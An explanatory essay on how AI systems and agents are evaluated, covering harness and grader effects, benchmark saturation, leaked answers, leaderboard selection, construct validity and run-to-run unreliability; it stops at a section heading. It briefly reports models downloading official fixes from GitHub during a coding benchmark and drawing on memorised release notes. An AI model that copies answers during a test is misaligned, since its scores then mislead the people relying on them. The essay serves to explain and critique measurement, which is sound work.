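# Why testing AI systems became an industry priority

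## What is being tested, and how a test result becomes a claim

An evaluation of an AI system, or "eval", is a procedure that gives the system tasks, grades what it does and reports the result. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so people can use it to compare systems. Researchers have compared their methods on shared benchmarks since the 1960s, but for most of that time few people other than researchers and their funders were interested in the scores. Between about 2023 and 2026, developers, the companies that buy from them, investors, insurers and governments all came to want test results, and some of them now base decisions on those results.

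Most of the AI systems being tested are built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that also takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. The model cannot operate these tools by itself, so other software has to show it the instructions and the list of tools, carry out the tool calls it writes, feed the results back as text, and decide when to stop. In a test, this software is called the harness (many papers write "scaffold"). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

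### One test, taken apart

A task is a single problem with a defined starting point and criteria for success. A grader decides whether an attempt passes, and it can be a program, a human expert or another model. The settings include the number of attempts, the time limit and whether the internet is available. The score is usually the share of tasks passed.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. It writes 100 requests as customers would phrase them, and pairs each with a copy of the order database and the correct end result. The shop refunds orders only within 30 days of delivery, so in some tasks the correct result is no refund. The harness gives the model a page of instructions, a tool that looks up orders and a tool that issues refunds. The settings allow one attempt per request. The grader is a short program that inspects the database afterwards and passes the attempt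 if it finds exactly the right refund, or none where none was due. The agent passes 62 tasks.

Now the shop changes the harness but not the model. In 15 of the failed attempts, the payment system had timed out and the harness had ended the run. The new harness waits and tries again. Twelve of the 15 attempts now succeed, and the score rises to 74.

Next the shop returns to the first harness and changes the grader. A second language model now reads the conversation and decides whether the customer received a correct and polite answer. In nine of the failed attempts, the agent had promised the right amount and then entered a wrong one. The new grader reads only the conversation, so it passes all nine and the score rises to 71. A stricter grader checks the database again and also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before deciding on a refund. The agent had skipped that step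 in ten of its 62 original successes, so the score drops to 52.

The same model has now scored 52, 62, 71 and 74. Only the 71 is clearly wrong, because it counts nine cases as successes even though the customers did not get the right amount of money. The other three scores accurately measure different things, and a company could quote any of them on a sales page.

Real scores can change by much more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, which made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

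A faulty test can also make models look better than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models had tied at 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model had scored 96.8. The harness was doing the hard parts (retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the data), which left the models almost nothing to get wrong. The grader looked at the form of the submission and the agent's own report, so it gave invented records the same score as correct ones. When the team made the models do the hard parts themselves and graded the results against the true records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Fixing only the grader had left every model tied, and fixing only the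 harness had produced differences that the old grader scored wrongly.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters when nothing is broken. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their cases, the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming harness. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. These figures come from leaderboards and vendors, and they lack a control showing how much scores vary when someone reruns the same model in the same harness.

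Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, supplied that control. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a plain rerun. No harness led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a gap of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. But the OpenCode harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Web access mattered more than any of these differences. In early runs that allowed it, 71% of the attempts by models from two developers had downloaded the official repair from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

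The kind of task probably matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, and found strong agreement on a version of CORE-Bench (0.85) but little on a web-browsing benchmark (0.15), with wide margins of error on both. So a gap of a few points between two good programming harnesses is usually just chance variation between runs. A harness that stops too early or does the model's work for it can change scores by more than that.

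### From a score to a claim

On its own, the shop's first result supports a narrow statement: in this harness, by this grader, the agent passed 62 of these 100 tasks. Nobody needs to know that. The shop wants to know how the agent will do next month. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from one to the other as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A stands for the extra assumptions without which I does not follow.

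The modest inference that the agent will handle about 62% of future refund requests requires three assumptions. The test requests must have played no part in building the model (if they did, the test suffers from contamination). They must be independent samples from the same stream as future requests. And there must be enough of them; with 100, chance alone could shift the result by roughly ten points either way. The bolder inference that the agent "can do customer service" requires more. Performance on refunds would have to predict performance on complaints, cancellations and lost parcels, and the grader would have to define success as the shop does. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference first, listing what it requires, gathering evidence for and against each requirement, and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports.

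People who skip this can end up with an accurate score they have no use for. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes the Netflix Prize, a public contest that offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of film recommendations. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning entry. The gain did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company was moving from DVDs to streaming and had better data than star ratings.

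*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in US research, industry and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against them. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. Interviewees who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions and did further checks. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the pattern makes sense because a buyer learns more when a system fails an easy test than when it passes.

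### Can it, will it every time, could it do harm

Different tests measure different properties, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Capability is what a system can do, and testers usually report it as an average success rate, such as the shop's 62%.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how bad its failures are. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, by Anthropic's calculation. Average scores can hide large differences in reliability. In the repaired trade-data benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly tied on average, at 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero and Haiku's scored 0.787. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as independent of raw capability,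 so testers have to measure it separately.

Safety testing looks for ways a system could cause harm. The shop might test whether someone can talk the agent into refunding another person's order. The developer of a general-purpose model also has to test whether it could help an attacker break into computer systems. The burden of proof is reversed here, because a developer who underestimates a dangerous ability may release a model that has it, while a shop that underestimates its agent loses only some convenience. The CORE-Bench score that rose from 42% to 95% shows how much a first attempt at testing can underestimate a model.

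### Four activities, one word

The term "evals" now covers four activities with different purposes. One is public benchmarking, which is used to compare AI systems. The tasks are open to everyone, and the scores appear in research papers, leaderboards and product launches.

A company's tests of its own product are part of quality assurance, the routine checks it runs before and after release to make sure the product meets its requirements. These tests can be small, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It also advises teams to separate hard tasks, which show progress, from regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything and which the agent should pass nearly every time. Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its tests around three demands on its agent that no public leaderboard would measure: don't break things,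 do what the user asked, and do it well.

Developers and government institutes test for dangerous abilities by checking whether a model could give real help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about safeguards. In an outside audit, an organisation that did not build the system either tests it or checks the builder's own tests. These audits are a form of assurance, which is evidence meant to give someone other than the builder justified confidence.

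Testing methods do not transfer easily from one activity to another. Guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out "red-team" testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. The readership of evaluation reports has also widened. When the US standards agency NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026, it hoped to hear from users of these reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists. In August it released a draft method for organisations that want to build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

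### How benchmarks got here

Benchmarks began with laboratories sharing data informally. In the early 1960s Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed his set of handwritten characters to anyone who asked, and called it an incomplete and temporary standard. Benchmarks became an institution because a funder needed them. By the 1970s American research on speech recognition and machine translation had fallen so far short of its promises that government funding dried up. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, revived the funding by having every group work on the same task and NIST, as a neutral party, score the results on shared data. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes one of the first products, a collection of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon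 testing themselves every hour. NIST has lately returned to the idea with a programme that scores models on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports.

Translation was harder to score, because a text has many good translations. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes how, in July 1992, DARPA compared three systems it was funding. Twelve people who did not know the source languages read the English output and answered multiple-choice questions about it, while professional translators judged its accuracy. Image labelling was much easier to score automatically. The ImageNet competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, gave programs photographs to label. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least a quarter of them wrong. In 2012, a neural network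 named AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The competition then became the showcase for the deep learning methods that today's language models also use.

Tests became broader with language models. MMLU (2020) consists of exam-style questions from 57 subjects, and Stanford's HELM (2022) combines many tasks and several measures. Companies soon used the scores to sell their models. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks, claimed the best score yet on 30 of them, and announced that Gemini had passed "human performance" on MMLU. Orr and Kang regard such figures as a way to generate "hype, interest, and investment". That is a harsh reading, but it is hard to dismiss when the figures appear in a launch announcement. Wayne had needed scores to persuade the officials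 who controlled a research budget, whereas Google was addressing customers and investors, few of whom would ever run the tests themselves.

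## Why public benchmark scores stopped settling the question

Customers reading a launch announcement usually have only the published scores to judge a model by, and since 2024 those scores have become less reliable. Leading models reached top scores on tests that the designers expected to stay difficult for years. Test questions and answers leaked into training data. Developers could test many versions of a model and publish the best result. Some tests were never good measures of the abilities that readers inferred from the scores.

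### Saturation

A test can distinguish two models only by the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. As both models approach full marks, few such questions remain. A test is called saturated when the leading systems score too high for it to distinguish them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed its FrontierMath benchmark to resist this. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, tells the history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026). By November 2024, older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models. That month Epoch published 300 new problems built with more than 60 mathematicians, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Most of the contributors were professors or postdocs, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a program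 could grade. Epoch wrote that some of these problems might resist AI for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. These changes account for part of the rise. But 31 of the original 50 problems needed no correction, and the first models failed nearly all of those too.

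Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed one. Even a far stronger model could beat it by only one problem. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows that a saturated test can hide large differences between models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, six leading models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, and GPT-6 Astra was 1.4 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, the gap between the same two models was 42 points.

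A test can also be too hard to rank models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which a model has to write a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Four other models solved none, so the test could not rank those four.

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), Epoch argues that the tests now becoming less useful are text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for a human expert to finish in several hours. It still sees plenty of room for tests that use images, run much longer, need a skilled judge, or go beyond what experts can do. These tests take more time and money to build.

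### Leaked answers and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that looked sound.

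In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

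Most of the faults were in the hidden tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one task is to improve the handling of Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the task description, so a working repair that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

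About 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the leaders were already at 81%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth six points, as much as scores had risen in the previous six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which helped it guess a parameter that the hidden tests required.

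That was a sign of contamination, so OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the official repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for it.

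The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested a possible strategic motive in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better than they are, especially those with open-source models. That is possible, but OpenAI's own model was also contaminated, and the company was soon equally critical of the replacement it had recommended, a harder benchmark of the same kind called SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the new faults made the benchmark too easy, because the hidden tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

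Faulty tests usually lower scores and contamination raises them, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much each affected it.

### Publishing the best of many

Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) seemed to avoid both problems. A visitor types in any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The questions are always new, and there is no answer key to leak. A statistical method turns millions of votes into a score for each model, and the resulting leaderboard became the most closely watched in the industry.

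In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that Arena let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and then choose which to release. Meta tested 27 such versions in the weeks before it launched its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories and suspect that only certain companies knew of the option.

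Choosing the best of many inflates a score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the same true quality *q*. Each measured score is *q* plus a random error, because each version meets a different sample of visitors and questions. Call the standard deviation of that error *s*. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best of the ten scores falls below some level only if all ten do. One score has a 93.3% chance of falling below *q* + 1.5*s*, and ten scores all do so with probability 0.933 to the tenth power, which is one half. So in half of all cases the winner lies more than 1.5*s* above its true quality. The average inflation is slightly larger:

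E[best of 10] ≈ *q* + 1.54*s*

For two versions the figure is about 0.56*s*, and for 27 about 2*s*.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, *s* is about 11. Publishing the best of ten equal versions would then add about 17 points, and the best of 27 about 22. On Arena's scale, a model with a 22-point lead over another wins about 53 of every 100 votes between them. That is a small difference in quality, but the leaderboard is crowded enough for it to move a model up several places.

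The versions a company tests differ in quality, so choosing the best one raises the score by more than it would if they were equal. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, they found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Random error of the size in their first experiment would raise it by only about 20, so most of the simulated gain presumably comes from real differences between the versions.

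Some of that extra gain might be a real improvement, but only at pleasing Arena's voters. The team also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. The model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard, which confused people who had tried it and thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use. Arena later changed its policies.

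Arena first responded to the study by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing, rightly objecting that a company still gains if it can test dozens of versions and release the winner. Collecting new votes after the release would remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from tailoring the model to the voters.

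Some of LMArena's other objections were stronger. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes a claim that private testing can add 100 points or more, arguing that the simulated numbers had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues do give two figures that are hard to reconcile, 100 points for ten versions in a summary and 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena also counts open models as 40.9% of its leaderboard, against the 8.8% it attributes to the researchers. The gap seems to come from different definitions of "open", since the lower number leaves out models whose developers publish only the weights. Neither correction affects the finding about private testing.

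Product launches involve a milder form of selection. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives each model's best score across effort settings. If several settings are about equally good, the highest score is partly luck.

### A score for something else

A score may support the wrong conclusion even when none of these problems is present. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to talk about. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, it is one of the assumptions that must hold before a score supports an inference. A test of "intelligence" has high construct validity if models that do well on it are in some sense intelligent. If its validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

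*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It examines how well the benchmarks' tasks measure the abilities they are meant to test. The reviewers warn that weak links between tasks and abilities lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly grounded policy. They provide a checklist for people building new benchmarks.

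One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure is to compare its scores with those of other tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should give different results. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

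FrontierMath shows how large the gap can be between what people say a benchmark tests and what it measures. People describe Tier 4 as a test of research mathematics, but the program that grades it checks only the final answer, which a model can get right without being able to prove it. When the tier opened, models had solved three of its problems between them, using assumptions that were correct but that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told QbitAI that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts and that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

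The Erdős set also tests research mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it in the same month. That score is distorted too, because the model has to find a proof and then write it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with $300 of computing per problem. An earlier OpenAI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. When Epoch allowed larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

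### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The field made a lot of progress by competing on public benchmarks, which is odd if they have so many faults. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has the most developed explanation. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he concedes nearly all of the critics' points. Statisticians had advised researchers to lock test data in a vault, but researchers put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years. In theory, this should have made the results worthless.

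Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though absolute scores do not. A model that labels 80% of the pictures correctly in one collection may do much worse on another that looks similar, but the better of two models on the first is usually the better one on the second. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agree with rankings on the far bigger ImageNet, and those agree with rankings on many other datasets. The strictest test was ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

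A researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which one scores higher. If a flaw in a test lowers every model's score by about five points, the better design still ranks first. Thousands of such choices can add up to real progress even though no single score means what it appears to mean.

The ImageNot experiment worked because the researchers controlled what each model had learned from. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and people outside the company, and to some extent inside it, cannot be sure what those collections contained. A flaw that affects models unequally can change their ranking. Suppose that, without memorised answers, model A can repair 60% of a benchmark's software bugs and model B 57%, but B has memorised the repairs for a random tenth of the tasks. B then scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.57, or 61%, and passes A. Hardt acknowledges this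 problem and proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all of them are equally well prepared. A developer can do that with its own models, but a customer who rents competing companies' models over the internet usually cannot.

He also points out that language model benchmarks tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order sensitive to things that should not matter. Suppose model B beats model A on three of five tasks, and the benchmark gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. B leads by three points to two. Then a weak model, C, is added, which comes last on B's three tasks but places between A and B on the other two. A now leads by seven points to six, although A's and B's answers are the same as before.

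Published results give some idea of how well rankings hold up among today's leading models. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists these scores on two programming tests:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

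The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.03, close to zero. This is a harsh test of Hardt's claim because it covers only six models, and four of them are within 1.4 points of each other on DeepSWE, so chance could easily have changed their order. Hardt's image models spanned nearly a decade of improvement, and a similar range of language models would probably rank much more consistently across the two tests. GPT-6 Astra also comes first on both. But chance does not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with the leaders on one test and 39 points behind on the other. Hardt's argument therefore holds best for a laboratory comparing designs it trained itself, or for comparing models several generations apart, and is weakest for someone choosing between current rival models.

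Most buyers have to choose between agents, but they also need to know how often an agent will fail, which Hardt concedes benchmarks never offered. A shop that wants to automate refunds can't tell from a ranking whether the best agent will fail on 4% of requests or 38%, and that determines whether it can use the agent at all.

### Fresh, private and repeated

Developers have responded partly by writing newer tests. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to those flaws might have affected the result, so it built another version from flaws published in the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop. Either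 way, a customer who saw only the perfect score would have overestimated how well the model exploits new flaws.

Epoch expects solutions to its Erdős problems to end up in training data, though, so it plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when those models' training data ended.

Keeping the tasks private slows this down. OpenAI now calls for privately written benchmarks and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. But private tests raise a problem of trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. It does not seem to have gained from this access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, a difference Epoch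 does not consider statistically significant. People could check this only because Epoch had withheld some problems and said so.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods, including the risk that fewer people can notice mistakes. The errors in FrontierMath went largely uncorrected for more than a year, and Epoch began its full audit after OpenAI, which could see many of the benchmark's problems, found more errors than expected.

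A buyer can avoid much of this by writing its own test. The shop could build one from last month's refund requests, which no developer has seen. The main drawback is that the shop has to rerun the test whenever the vendor updates the model, an engineer changes the harness, or the refund policy changes. A developer with hundreds of products on one model has to do this for all of them, and the harder tests are expensive to run even once. GPT-6 Astra's single pass through the Erdős problems cost about $20,000 in computing. Many companies would rather pay someone else to write the tasks and keep them secret, and some firms now make a living from this.

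## Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

A test that no developer has seen prevents leaked answers, but running it once shows a company only what the agent did that time. An agent that passes 80 of 100 tasks today may pass a different 80 tomorrow, a problem that buyers of ordinary software rarely face.

### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

Suppose a programmer writes a function that adds sales tax. For a $100 order and a rate of 8%, it should return $108. If it does so today, it will do so tomorrow, and if it also handles $50 correctly, it almost certainly handles $51. The programmer only needs to rerun the tests after changing the code.

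An agent may answer the same request differently on two runs, partly because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

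In practice, a model often does not give the same answer to the same request, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example. A computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. In an article that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that this effect of batch size is the main cause of the variation. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers cannot see or control.

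These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. A difference in the last digit can then change which token the software picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word. In one Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). Engineers can fix this by making the chips add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but a company that rents a model has to rely on the vendor to do it.

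A small change in the wording a model generates can lead an agent to take a different action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents answering research questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs of the same question. Inconsistent behaviour also predicted failure. An automated test of such an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next, even if the code hasn't changed.

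A function that calculates tax accepts only an amount and a rate, but an agent that handles refunds receives much more varied input. Customers can word a request in countless ways, change their minds halfway through or attach a photo, and the agent may have to read web pages and documents that nobody anticipated. Success on one wording is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent will succeed on another.

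The model can also change. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.7 a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, but warned that the new model could split the same text into up to 35% more tokens and that it reasons for longer at higher effort settings. A company that had set its budget and time limits for the old model would have to recheck them. A model may change even if its name doesn't. In the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports the model's test results and known risks, OpenAI notes that the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch.

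### Errors over many steps

Agents work in steps, and each step is an opportunity to go wrong. If a task has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

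This calculation assumes that every error is fatal, but agents can notice some of their mistakes. If the agent repairs four out of every five errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%, and it completes about 82% of the 20-step tasks.

The steps may also not be independent. Suppose an agent misreads the request in 5% of runs and gets every step wrong in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Its success rate per step is still 95%, yet it completes 95% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which examines an agent with access to files, tools and messages, describes how a misunderstanding at an early step can affect the files it opens and the messages it sends later. Clustering errors in a few runs raises the completion rate, but each bad run can do more damage because the agent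 carries on confidently for all 20 steps.

Each step may also get harder as a task gets longer. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users found that it became erratic in long ones. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, how quickly errors accumulate as tasks get longer is still an open research question. The 36% figure is a reasonable warning about long tasks, but measuring an agent's real completion rate requires running it on whole tasks.

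### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task *k* times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

For a whole test, evaluators average these over the tasks.

Consider two agents that both average 80%. Agent A has an 80% chance on every task. Agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Over five attempts they look quite different:

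| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For an agent that averages 80%, pass^5 is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks, as with A, and highest when they are concentrated on certain tasks, as with B. It can therefore be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

Agent A suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a repair and use automated tests to pick one that works. An agent handling a refund request gets only one attempt, so a shop would be better off with Agent B, provided it can identify the requests B always fails and give them to staff. With A, every customer has a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, and two people with identical cases may get different decisions.

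An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, a system that operates a computer through its screen, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts when running on GPT-5, but only 36% all ten times. On the remaining 42%, the result changed from run to run. In 2024, τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. Even the best agents then succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of tasks, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*.

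If an agent keeps making the same mistake, retrying helps less than the formula for pass@k suggests. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model it tested reliably completed 52% of a set of routine office tasks. GPT and Claude models passed some tasks on some runs and failed them on others, and in about 74% of these cases all the failed runs missed the same thing. Models from rival companies also failed the same tasks in the same way, so asking another model to check the work may not catch the error. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and benefits if the problem looks hard, but the pattern is plausible for models trained on much the same text.

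### Standards for aircraft and reactors

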